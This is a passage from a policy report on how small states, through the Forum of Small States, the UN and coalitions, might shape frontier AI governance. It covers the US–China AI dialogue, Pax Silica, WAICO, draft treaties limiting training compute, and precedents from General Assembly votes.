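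If the two sides did agree on testing methods, companies that had to satisfy regulators in both countries might use the same tests everywhere, and small states could end up with a global standard that they had no part in writing. This might suit many of them, since few could design such tests themselves. They would have more reason to object if the tests did not cover their languages or the ways their ministries use AI. So far, one side expects an exchange of good practice, but the two have not produced a joint testing standard.

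Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the leaders' summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies. Singapore, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea belong to APEC but took no part in this bilateral meeting. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, a stance that Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described as a rejection of global regulation. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

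The only new AI commitment from Shenzhen became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the promise both broadly, saying humans should take part in "any military decisions" by AI, and much more narrowly, saying neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

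There are good reasons to be cautious about this agreement. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it, although Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence and decides, or that someone presses a button when software recommends it. The commitment also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not restrict what a company may train or release.

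It is also unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date, and neither appears to have reported a separate session since. The leaders' conversation may have replaced it. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs and the trade truce still to settle. No member of the Forum of Small States belongs to the G20 in its own right, though the European Union and the African Union represent some of them there.

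Meanwhile, the US has been making rules on its own. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Bessent said the US had "curtailed" this remote access. The restriction would directly affect any small state that hosts such data centres, even though it had no part in writing the rule. Such export controls may shape small states' access to frontier AI sooner than anything the two powers agree in their dialogue.

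### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a summit in Washington and a short declaration. The declaration covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories, data centres and frontier models. Signatories agree to look for joint projects and investments, reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", which in practice mainly means China.

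These are political commitments, not treaty obligations. Members do not promise to test frontier models, report incidents or limit training. A country joins by signing the declaration, but it needs the agreement of the United States, which runs the coalition. A country with nothing to contribute to the supply chain has no obvious way to join. A small state with a port, a chip industry, a large investment fund or useful minerals is a more natural partner than one that mainly wants to buy AI services.

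In mid-November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times and does not name the eight. The agreement's relationship to Pax Silica is unclear. The two cover similar subjects, so the agreement may be a project of the coalition or a commitment among some of its members. The count of nine governments is best treated as provisional until the text is easier to find, and it does not show how large Pax Silica is.

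Pax Silica could still affect a frontier AI regime. Any limit on training would be easier to enforce if the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines acted together, and several of them work with Washington in the coalition. Its members could also use this cooperation to decide who gets chips and on what terms. For now, the coalition aims to secure supply and keep ahead of China rather than to make frontier AI safe for everyone.

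### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and the government suggested putting its headquarters there. China presented WAICO as a way to cooperate on innovation, narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. Those goals are close to what the forum's members asked for when Singapore and Rwanda consulted them on the playbook.

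The obligations of WAICO membership are harder to establish. In September 2026 Singapore said that China had invited it to take part and that it would consider the invitation alongside its wider relations with China and others. It also said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no common position on either WAICO or Pax Silica (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026)). Singapore's account suggests that countries join at China's invitation, at least for now, but it is unclear from this account how WAICO would make decisions, what membership would cost, or whether members would have to follow common rules.

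The 28 partnerships that China formed in July indicate how much interest it can attract, but they should not be taken as a count of WAICO's members. A partnership might involve training, equipment or a general promise to cooperate, and Asia Times did not equate partnership with membership. Small states considering WAICO would do well to ask for written details, particularly on voting and on whether access to Chinese models and computing power depends on membership.

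### What a fuller regime might ask of small states

None of these bodies is working on all the main elements of a frontier AI regime. Researchers have tried to fill the gap with draft agreements, and two from 2025 show how much the demands on small states could vary.

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a near-total halt to progress at the frontier. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10^24 operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 could go ahead under supervision. The ceiling would be about a twentieth of the 2 × 10^25 operations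 that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates it took to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models.

Verification under the agreement would rely heavily on tracking chips. Governments would have to locate any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, register it and allow monitoring. They would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify.

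This would require even a small state with no frontier developers to find its larger computing clusters, admit inspectors and pass laws against certain kinds of research. Sixteen H100s fit into two standard servers, so a university, a weather service or one of the national data centres that the playbook suggests for sensitive work could exceed the threshold. The coalition would also keep advanced chips from countries that refused to join.

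In return, small states would get protection from a danger they could not prevent themselves. Whether that is a good bargain depends largely on how likely the danger is thought to be. The plan's supporters can point out that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm small countries as well as large ones. A minister in a poor country might answer that the ban would freeze an unequal distribution of AI, with the richest countries holding most of the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist, and that better training methods could weaken the agreement by producing more capable AI with less computing power.

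Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and suggested a less drastic option in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Their treaty would also set a computing threshold, but developers could exceed it if they accepted strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the security protecting them from theft, and the company's risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

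A small state with no developer above the threshold would have little to do under this treaty and would struggle to influence it. Singapore has a safety institute and could take part in the audits, but most forum members have none and would have to rely on other countries' judgement about when to pause. They could reasonably ask to see the audit results, to run a shared institute with their neighbours, or to vote on the rules the institutes apply.

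Scher and colleagues propose verifying compliance mainly by monitoring hardware, which requires every country with enough chips to cooperate. Scholefield and colleagues would rely more on auditing frontier AI companies, which are concentrated in very few countries. A small state worried about inspectors and paperwork would probably prefer the second approach, while one that feared secret projects might prefer the first, since audits cannot cover undeclared models.

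Small states would have the most to ask for on benefit-sharing. The usual precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI version might offer computing power, free use of approved models, or money for training officials. The comparison is weak because many countries that signed the nuclear treaty could have built a bomb eventually, so their promise was valuable to the nuclear powers. Few forum members could train a frontier model, so it would be harder for them to obtain benefits by promising not to. They could instead offer cooperation on chip tracking, inspections and data centres within their borders.

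Incident reporting would be the easiest element to build from what already exists. A wider agreement could define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting it, and give every affected country a right to be notified. The US–China channel does none of this yet, but it gives small states a specific text to try to influence if either government shows them a draft.

### The tracks in December 2026

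| Track | Participants | Subject | Binding? | How a small state gets a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | AI's risks and benefits; warnings of serious incidents | No treaty published; political commitments only | It cannot; it can lobby either government |
| Pax Silica | The United States and governments that have signed its declaration | Supply chains for AI, from minerals to models | No | By signing the declaration, with US agreement |
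| US-led supply-chain pact of November 2026 | Nine governments, according to EconoTimes | Protecting AI technology and supply networks from China-related risks | Unclear | Unclear |
| WAICO | China and countries that accept its invitation | Cooperation on AI development and governance | Unclear | By invitation from China |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | AI governance in general | No | Automatically, as a UN member |

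## Three views of what the forum could do in frontier AI negotiations

Ministers and researchers who want small states to have a say over frontier AI disagree about how those states might get one. Some think small states can be heard if they act together, which would make the Forum of Small States a natural place to organise. Others emphasise that the forum can help indirectly by training officials, spreading information and supporting members who chair talks, without ever bargaining as a bloc. Sceptics can argue that the forum is the wrong body for this because the great powers and the AI companies set the terms. They would have small states work through issue-by-issue coalitions or regional bodies, or deal directly with the companies.

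Hardly anyone has publicly argued about the forum and frontier AI in exactly these terms. Most of the statements are about small states or coalitions in general, so applying them to the forum is often this report's inference. Singaporeans have made arguments for all three views, and four prominent ones did so in October 2026 alone. Singapore has the resources to try all three approaches at once, but a mission of three or four diplomats probably has to choose.

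### Acting together

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the most ambitious proposal in his statement to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026. He wanted governments to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, usually leaving the details to later agreements, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan also suggested an international institution that would do for AI some of what the ITU does for telecommunications and the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

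He warned of loss of control over autonomous systems, rogue actors using AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. These risks were much closer to the frontier AI debate than anything in the playbook. He asked for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also said that any lasting arrangement must give all states a meaningful stake, including those without the "most advanced models, the deepest pockets or the largest set of armaments".

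In the same speech, Balakrishnan favoured universal rules because they make other countries' behaviour more predictable, restrain the arbitrary use of power and "maximise autonomy even when power is unequally distributed" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly*, 2026). One of his examples was civil aviation, where common international standards help 100,000 flights a day operate safely. Countries that don't build aircraft can still benefit from those standards. But small states may have less leverage over AI than over air travel, because airlines need permission to land in other countries, while a company can often offer an AI model abroad over the internet without permission.

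Balakrishnan developed the argument on 15 October 2026 at Singapore International Cyber Week, an annual conference. He said that a few powerful states and big technology companies must not monopolise rules for technologies that affect everyone (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). Decisions in company boardrooms about access, deployment and safeguards have consequences far beyond national borders, he said, and some of these companies are worth more than some UN member states. Governments are still responsible for national security, international law and the use of force.

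Balakrishnan proposed a "new compact" in which governments, technology companies and the wider international community would start from a blunt shared assessment of the risks and then work out common norms. The headline of CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026) mentions only small states, but Balakrishnan said that consensus had to include all nation states, small and developing ones among them.

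The speech gave two arguments that small states could get such a say. One was based on interdependence: Balakrishnan said that even the superpowers would not monopolise the whole "technology stack", meaning all the tools and infrastructure needed to build and run an application. If every country depends on others for some part of the stack, every country has a reason to listen to others. This is a good argument for countries that supply something others need, but it is much weaker for a country that only buys AI services.

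Balakrishnan also argued from experience. Singapore chaired a UN working group on the security of information technology from 2021 to 2025, and he said it showed that countries could still find consensus and establish norms in a fractured world. The precedent is relevant because the group dealt with a technical subject on which the great powers distrust each other. However, Singapore's role was that of chair, and the consensus was among UN members generally, so the example supports the case for chairing at least as well as the case for small states acting as a group.

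Balakrishnan also compared the present with the era of the British and Dutch East India companies, which could raise armies, negotiate treaties and govern territory, though he said he hoped today's companies were not the same. The British East India Company's home government took over its powers in India in 1858. By analogy, Washington and Beijing would be best placed to restrain AI developers, which is not entirely encouraging for small states.

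Neither report on the October speech mentions the forum. The link between the forum and a fair say for small states comes from the playbook's fourth chapter, where Singapore and Rwanda argued that small states gain "overall heft" by working together. The chapter, as IMDA published it, names Digital FOSS as a possible "seed" for such a community. In a comment for the playbook, Slovakia's digital ministry added a commercial motive, saying that building consensus on AI governance makes small states more visible and helps them "broaden interoperable markets for their businesses".

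Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, explained in February 2026 why the UN was the right place for this. Many AI initiatives, frameworks and institutions were competing by then, and Teo said the UN's "unique value lies in its legitimacy and inclusiveness". Small states also don't need an invitation to take part there.

Together, these statements support a stronger argument than any of the ministers has made in public. The forum's 108 members are a majority of the General Assembly, which could decide whether to open talks on a framework convention, who may take part and what the talks should cover. Members could agree on one or two narrow requests, such as a right for every affected country to be warned of a serious AI incident, and vote together on those without needing a common position on every article.

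Even if one accepts this reconstruction, the forum would need allies, because important questions in the General Assembly require a two-thirds majority of those voting, or 129 votes if all 193 members vote. It might find some among larger states. President Recep Tayyip Erdogan of Turkey, which has more than 80 million people, also called for an international legal framework for AI at the UN in September. The harder problem is that the General Assembly can open a negotiation but cannot make the United States or China join the resulting treaty.

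### Helping without bargaining

*Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024) is the fullest account of how small states get results. The International Peace Institute, a think tank in New York, produced it with researchers from RSIS in Singapore. The report identifies four "tools of the trade": expertise, chairing, coalitions and mediation. It is sympathetic to small states and to Singapore, whose UN mission was a partner in the project and whose foreign minister wrote the foreword. It draws on roundtables and interviews with small-state diplomats, so it is a good guide to how they see their own work.

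Individual countries or small groups can use all four tools without the forum taking a position. Lupel and colleagues do not conclude from this that the forum should avoid bargaining, and they write that small states are well placed to "coordinate positions on emerging technologies". The argument that the forum's best contribution is indirect is therefore an inference from their evidence.

Small foreign ministries cannot follow everything, so many choose a few subjects and try to become recognised authorities on them. Some negotiations depend on technical details, and Lupel and colleagues argue that in talks on international finance, for instance, mastery of the subject "translates directly into bargaining leverage". Estonia joined the Security Council in 2020 as a recognised expert in cybersecurity and held the council's first formal meeting on the subject the following year. Switzerland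 made twenty submissions between 2003 and 2010 to bodies supporting the negotiation of a biodiversity agreement, and supplied ideas that helped prevent deadlock.

Singapore is trying to do something similar with frontier AI safety. In May 2026 it hosted a second scientific exchange with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including frontier developers and government safety institutes. They produced a new edition of the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. Since only 13 countries took part, most of the forum's 108 members cannot have had anyone there. On the indirect view, the forum's job would be to share what Singapore learns with the other members.

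Digital FOSS already has a channel for this. More than 25 countries had joined its fellowship and executive programmes by September 2024, a little over a year after they began. One programme is for senior officials and UN ambassadors and the other is for mid-level officials, so a government could in principle train both its negotiator and the official who writes the brief. The topics have included cross-border data flows, on which small states have practical experience. In February Teo called for capacity building so that all countries could "meaningfully engage with the technical evidence". Capacity building of that kind on frontier AI would need a different syllabus.

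Chairing is probably the most powerful of the four tools. A chair can write the first draft (the "zero draft" in UN terms), ask each party privately what it could accept, and steer the order and pace of the talks. When Ireland and Kenya jointly ran negotiations on the UN's 2030 development agenda, they resisted major changes to the draft and set tight deadlines to extract concessions. Lupel and colleagues think small-state diplomats often suit the job because other countries find them less threatening and expect them to consult widely.

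Forum members already chair or facilitate negotiations on digital subjects. Sweden and Zambia, both members, co-facilitated the Global Digital Compact, and Slovakia used its chairmanships at the OECD in the way the playbook describes. The forum could give a member in the chair a quick way to test a draft with countries from every region. Because the forum is informal, members could react to a paragraph without committing their governments. But a chair has to appear impartial, and a diplomat who openly pushed small states' demands from the chair would soon lose the trust that made the position useful.

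Coalitions make an issue more visible and let their members share work. They often include larger countries and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). In 2016, for example, New Zealand started work on a Security Council resolution on protecting medical facilities and staff in wars. Five countries from five continents led the drafting, and 85 states co-sponsored it. Such a coalition needs a shared text and willing countries, but it doesn't need every small state. Members could use the forum to find partners, and those who disagreed could stay out.

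A mediator can carry messages between governments or help design their talks. Switzerland carries messages between the United States and Iran, which have no diplomatic relations, and handles American consular affairs in Tehran. Norway both carried messages and helped design the secret talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians. Small states also host events where rivals can meet, such as the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore.

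A forum member could try to apply this to the US–China incident channel. It might host technical discussions on what counts as a serious AI incident, or offer to pass on warnings to countries that the two powers do not plan to notify. The report does not suggest this, and neither power is known to want such help. The United States and China already talk directly, so they need an intermediary less than the United States and Iran do.

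The four tools make a plausible case for patient, low-profile support, but they also show how much depends on individual countries. Estonia, Switzerland and Singapore had specialists, money and years of preparation, and the forum can only partly shorten that process for others. Lupel and colleagues seem to recognise this, and recommend that small states consider permanent arrangements for sharing expertise where the benefits are large, through either new organisations or existing think tanks. The forum has no secretariat to do this work, so someone would have to build or pay for one.

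### Looking elsewhere

The sceptical view starts with the distribution of power. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, said in Stockholm on 20 October 2026 that no system of world order was possible without integral roles for the United States and China. In *Will the world ever get to a multipolar order?*, Tharman (2026) pointed out that the two countries have the largest markets, are the largest sources of innovation and hold the overwhelming share of the world's AI computing power. He was arguing for cooperation between them, but a sceptic could use the same facts to ask why either would let 108 small countries influence its rules.

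Realist scholars hold that international politics depends mainly on what the most powerful states want. Lupel and colleagues argue that this focus on great powers overlooks what small states contribute, and they cite Henry Kissinger's 2014 book *World Order* as its most notorious example. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power among their members. Robert Keohane, another American scholar, suggested in 1969 that a small power is a state whose leaders believe it could never significantly affect the international system, whether alone or in a small group.

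None of these works is about frontier AI, so what follows is a rough reconstruction of how their argument would apply to it. Frontier AI is an especially hard case for small states because a handful of companies in two countries build most of the leading models. If those two governments agree on rules, they can enforce many of them through their own laws and export controls. If they disagree, a majority vote in New York will not make them comply. The forum's meetings would then take up scarce diplomatic time on a text that mattered little. Under Keohane's definition, the forum could still have influence, since 108 countries are not a small group, but only if they can act together.

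Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, offers an alternative to large standing groups. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries other than the great powers should build coalitions "issue by issue", with partners who share enough common ground to act together. The resulting agreements on trade, investment and culture would form a "dense web of connections" that countries could draw on later. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, noted in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond great powers* (2026) that Carney was talking about middle powers such as Canada, and that his speech did not explain how the idea could work in practice. Carney gave examples in an address to Australia's parliament in March 2026.

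A coalition built around one demand is attractive for frontier AI because it starts with countries that already support the demand and can admit larger, more influential ones. The forum's members joined because of their population, which is a poor guide to their views on AI. A sceptic would add that a single-demand coalition can publish a text quickly because it doesn't have to satisfy members who would rather say nothing.

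Events in September 2026 support this. More than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on frontier AI on the sidelines of the General Assembly. Garekar reported that it called for binding international oversight by governments instead of self-regulation by companies. Finland and Norway led it and Singapore joined, so three forum members made a specific demand on frontier AI without using the forum. However, the declaration is not binding, and getting like-minded governments to sign a statement is easier than persuading the countries that host frontier developers to accept oversight.

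Singapore has also used other small coalitions. According to a May 2026 speech published by its defence ministry (MINDEF, 2026), it worked with the Netherlands and South Korea to convene global discussions on military AI. Neither partner is a small state by the forum's usual definition. Singapore also initiated the first Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which it signed with Chile and New Zealand in 2020. Starting with a few willing partners let the three countries write the rules before inviting others to join.

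Small states could also work through regional bodies. Singapore plans to use its turn as chair of ASEAN to bring the region's approaches to AI governance closer together, alongside work on cross-border data flows and smaller firms (Goh, 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*). ASEAN members are already exploring practical tools for AI safety testing, and Teo said in February that they aimed to develop a set of safety benchmarks reflecting the region's concerns. These plans are more concrete than anything Digital FOSS has announced on testing. A developer that wants to sell across Southeast Asia has some reason to care about the results, because the region includes large markets such as Indonesia.

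Regional bodies have their own disagreements. ASEAN's members can work together on testing tools, but CNA reported that they have no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica.

Some small states also deal directly with the companies. Denmark made technology a priority of its foreign policy in 2017 and set up a diplomatic presence in Silicon Valley. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October 2026 that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier AI firms for more transparency and cooperation on future threats. The aims included early warning when threats occur, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). The Straits Times has also reported that Anthropic will work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety and security, and that OpenAI supports Singapore's call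 for transparency about AI incidents.

These contacts could give Singapore useful information long before any treaty does. But Singapore can offer companies a safety institute, a national AI research plan worth 1 billion Singapore dollars and conferences that the developers already attend. A poorer forum member has much less to offer. Voluntary cooperation also lasts only as long as the company wants it, and a country that relies on one developer's goodwill may find it awkward to support strict rules for that developer.

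Teo Chee Hean, a former senior minister who now chairs Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, calls arrangements with this wider circle of partners "polylateral". On 28 October 2026 he said that such arrangements could help support global cooperation in areas such as AI guardrails as multilateral cooperation frayed. He argues that governments need these partners when cooperation among states falters. The headline of CNA's *Small countries need more cooperation with companies, NGOs in fractured world* (2026) lists them as companies and NGOs.

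Carney's and Teo Chee Hean's arguments show that small states have alternatives to the forum. The reconstructed sceptic goes further and claims that diplomats should prefer those alternatives. Neither Carney nor Teo is on record as calling the forum the wrong vehicle for frontier AI.

### What they concede to each other

Balakrishnan accepts much of the sceptics' account. In September he told the General Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt" to AI development, given the superpowers' rivalry and the companies' financial incentives. In October he said that engaging with technology firms was especially important for frontier AI. His proposed compact would include companies in the discussion, which makes it fairly similar to Teo Chee Hean's polylateral cooperation.

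Balakrishnan also accepts that smaller agreements are useful while universal ones are out of reach. In his September speech, AsiaOne reported, he praised two Asia-Pacific trade agreements as pragmatic ways to keep cooperation going, with the aim of widening participation and eventually bringing them into the global system. But he thinks bilateral and regional deals cannot replace rules that apply to everyone. In cybersecurity, regional and global efforts already work together. According to MINDEF, a regional centre that Singapore launched for ASEAN's defence ministers is helping member states implement 11 norms of responsible behaviour agreed at the UN.

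Lupel and colleagues concede that small states, especially poorer ones, are easily sidelined in discussions of AI governance, which tend to centre on the richer and larger countries where the industry is based. They also write that forming a coalition is often the most effective way for states to advance their interests. Anyone who cites their report to argue for training and chairing therefore has to accept that a coalition sometimes works better.

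Carney and Kane, whom the sceptics cite, both see some value in large groups, which weakens the sceptics' case. Carney said that in some cases the right coalition would be "the vast majority of nations", which on a suitable issue could include most of the forum. In her article for the European Leadership Network, Kane credits the forum and the UN's group of small island states with amplifying members' views and creating "pressure points" on subjects such as climate change. She opens with the Security Council elections of June 2026, in which Austria and Portugal won seats and Germany did not. The result shows that UN members don't always defer to size, although winning an election is easier than changing a treaty.

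Tharman comes closest to combining the three positions. He wants coalitions of willing countries to lay the groundwork for a reformed multilateral system, and he counts several smaller nations among the "bridge builders" who could create these coalitions. His examples include Singapore's digital trade agreements and its efforts to keep small states' voices heard at the UN. He still regards the United States and China as indispensable, so the bridge builders would have to engage both.

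### Where they part

The three views agree on much. They disagree mainly about where small states should focus their limited time, and the answer depends on three questions.

The forum does not negotiate, so the case for a collective voice holds only if the forum can change an agreement in some other way, or if willing members form a group that does negotiate, as 55 of them did for the Pact for the Future. The case for indirect influence requires only that the forum's training and contacts make its members better chairs, drafters and coalition partners. A sceptic would say those members would have succeeded anyway.

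**Do the forum's members want the same things from a frontier AI agreement?** If they agree on little beyond training and access to technology, any joint position on safety will have little substance. That would weaken the case for acting together and strengthen the case for issue-by-issue coalitions, which can leave out members with different aims. Training and information-sharing could continue, because neither requires agreement.

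If the United States, China and the AI companies need small states' consent because they want sites for data centres, cooperation with inspections or broad acceptance of their rules, small states could gain a great deal by setting conditions together. Otherwise, the forum's majority would give it little influence. The sceptics' alternatives would also be weaker, since a coalition of 20 countries or a regional body needs some way to influence the powerful too.

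## Can a forum that does not negotiate change an agreement?

Even the Small States Group, the forum's offshoot that takes positions on UN texts, does not negotiate them as a bloc. Burhan Gafoor told PassBlue in February 2024 that it was "still not a negotiating group", because each member already belonged to another one, such as the Group of 77 or the European Union. He said the group could look for solutions and offer views that cut across regions.

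Small states have changed some international agreements over the past fifteen years, mostly when one of their diplomats was running the talks or when a group of them repeated one demand for years and found larger allies. They usually won changes to wording, a procedure or a new meeting, and rarely a limit on what a great power may do. The forum itself did not take part in the negotiations in any of the five cases most relevant to AI.

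### Votes in the General Assembly

If all 193 members vote, a simple majority in the General Assembly is 97 votes and a two-thirds majority is 129. The forum's 108 members could pass an ordinary resolution on their own, but they would be 21 votes short of the two-thirds needed on an "important question", the UN Charter's term for matters such as peace and security, the budget and the admission of new members. Blocking a two-thirds majority takes 65 votes, and the Small States Group, with at most 64 countries, was at least one vote short.

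All members rarely vote, and the Assembly counts only yes and no votes towards a majority. When it appointed the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, 2 voted against and 2 abstained, so 72 members did not vote at all. With the same number of yes and no votes, a two-thirds majority would have required 80 votes, and 40 votes could have blocked it. A group of 64 countries that all turned up and voted the same way would therefore have more influence than its size suggests.

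The Assembly can also open treaty talks over the objections of powerful countries. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a UN convention against cybercrime, which Russia had proposed and the United States opposed. The forum has many more than 79 members, so in principle they could start negotiations on frontier AI in the same way.

The forum has never asked its members to vote together on a text like this. A speech to a forum reception in September 2024, published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), urged members to "stand up and be counted" because they were a majority, but did not propose a common vote. Many of them already belong to the Group of 77, which has more than 130 members and could reach two-thirds by itself, so it would not need the forum's help if votes alone could settle the rules for AI.

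General Assembly resolutions also generally do not bind states. The main exceptions concern the UN's own affairs, such as its budget and appointments. The Assembly could therefore appoint an AI panel against American wishes, but it could not order the United States to follow the panel's advice.

Most resolutions pass without a vote. One or two ambassadors "hold the pen", meaning they draft the text and revise it until nobody objects. Small states have more chances to influence a text during drafting than in a final vote.

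### The Small States Group and the 2024 summit

Small states were involved in the Summit of the Future before there was a text to negotiate. Gafoor told PassBlue that a group of small countries put forward a resolution welcoming *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General's report on reforming the UN, and that small countries then came together to call for a summit. Guterres (2024) also said, in *United Nations Secretary General Antonio Guterres message for the launch event*, that small states' ideas had shaped the summit and the Pact for the Future "from the very start". Such praise is expected in a message to a small-states event, but Gafoor at least identifies a specific resolution.

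Small states also shared the drafting. Germany and Namibia led the work on the Pact, and Sweden and Zambia led the Global Digital Compact, according to Global Policy Watch's *2024 Summit of the Future* (2024). Namibia has about 2.5 million people. All four ambassadors needed a text that every government could accept, so they could not simply write in what small states wanted.

The Small States Group gave its most specific proposals on the Compact on 29 February 2024. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), a machine-made transcript of that day's consultation, records Singapore speaking for 55 countries. The group wanted the Compact to cover three things: using digital technology, including AI, to speed up development; building countries' capacity; and global digital governance. It then suggested changes to the draft outline:

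- a commitment to promote digital public goods, such as open-source software and open data that anyone can use
- a broader heading for the chapter on governing AI, so that it also covered AI's development and use
- a new heading for the chapter on data, "ensuring data protection while promoting cross-border data flows"

The final Compact has a section on digital public goods and deals with cross-border data flows, but it adopted neither proposed heading. The AI chapter is still about governance, and the data chapter calls for "responsible, equitable and interoperable" governance approaches. The group therefore got much of the substance it wanted, but larger players wanted it too. Uganda, speaking for the Group of 77 just before Singapore, had also asked for digital public goods, and the United States supported "trusted" data flows across borders. It is hard to find a sentence in the Compact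 that depended on the Small States Group's input.

The group's choice of positions adds to this difficulty. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the group's members wanted to advance "middle-ground positions" in polarised negotiations. Such a position is likely to end up in the final text in some form, whoever proposes it. The group may still have helped by showing the drafters that countries in several regions could accept a compromise, but the text would contain little evidence of that influence.

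Some members supported two sets of positions at once. The United Arab Emirates endorsed the statements of both the Group of 77 and the Small States Group at the February consultation. Cabo Verde had done the same two weeks earlier, according to Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024). Singapore itself aligned with the Group of 77 and ASEAN that October in *Statement by Mr. Han Kaijie* (Han, 2024), delivered to a UN committee on digital technology. Members can endorse more than one group's statement as long as the statements are compatible. If they conflicted, a country would presumably follow the group that negotiates for it.

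On the day of the summit, the Pact's survival depended on a traditional bloc. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reported that Russia tabled a last-minute amendment, co-sponsored by Belarus, a forum member that had called for small-state unity in 2012, and others. The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 countries, moved that the Assembly not vote on the amendment. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reported that 143 countries supported this motion, 15 abstained and only six sided with Russia. Many small states must have been among the 143, but the African Group was organised enough to act for them within minutes.

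Support for the Small States Group has risen and fallen since then. Maliki Osman (2024), in *Remarks for 2Minister(FA) Maliki Osman at the Launch of IPI-RSIS Report*, counted a core group of 64 small states behind the summit process. In July 2025, 43 countries aligned with a Small States Group (2025) statement on the Pact's 2028 review. Two months later, Gafoor (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor*, put the number of countries behind another statement at both 50 and 52. Governments evidently sign on to one statement at a time, which suits countries that disagree on some subjects but means Singapore has to gather support again for each new text.

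### The Small Five and the veto

In 2012, Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland, known as the Small Five, made a bolder attempt to use the Assembly. They drafted a resolution on the Security Council's working methods, in which they asked the five permanent members to explain each veto and not to veto action against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

All five permanent members opposed the draft, even though it would not have bound them. The UN's legal counsel then advised that the draft needed votes from two-thirds of all members, or 129 countries, because it touched on Security Council reform. The sponsors, who had hoped to win with a simple majority, withdrew the text in May 2012 without a vote.

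Ten years later, in 2022, Liechtenstein returned with a smaller request, a resolution requiring the General Assembly to meet within ten days of any veto in the Security Council. Lupel and colleagues say this effectively holds the permanent members accountable, which overstates its effect, since a country that casts a veto only has to face a debate. But the resolution passed without a vote, and the Assembly has held such debates ever since.

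The timing explains much of the difference. Russia had vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine two months earlier, and the United States, Britain and France co-sponsored Liechtenstein's text. The permanent members, united in 2012, were now divided, and three of them expected the new rule to embarrass a rival.

Small states that have demands on frontier AI could learn from both attempts. The United States and China would probably resist requests to hold back more than requests to explain or notify. Either might even support a duty to report serious AI incidents if it believed the other had more to hide.

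### The island states and 1.5 degrees

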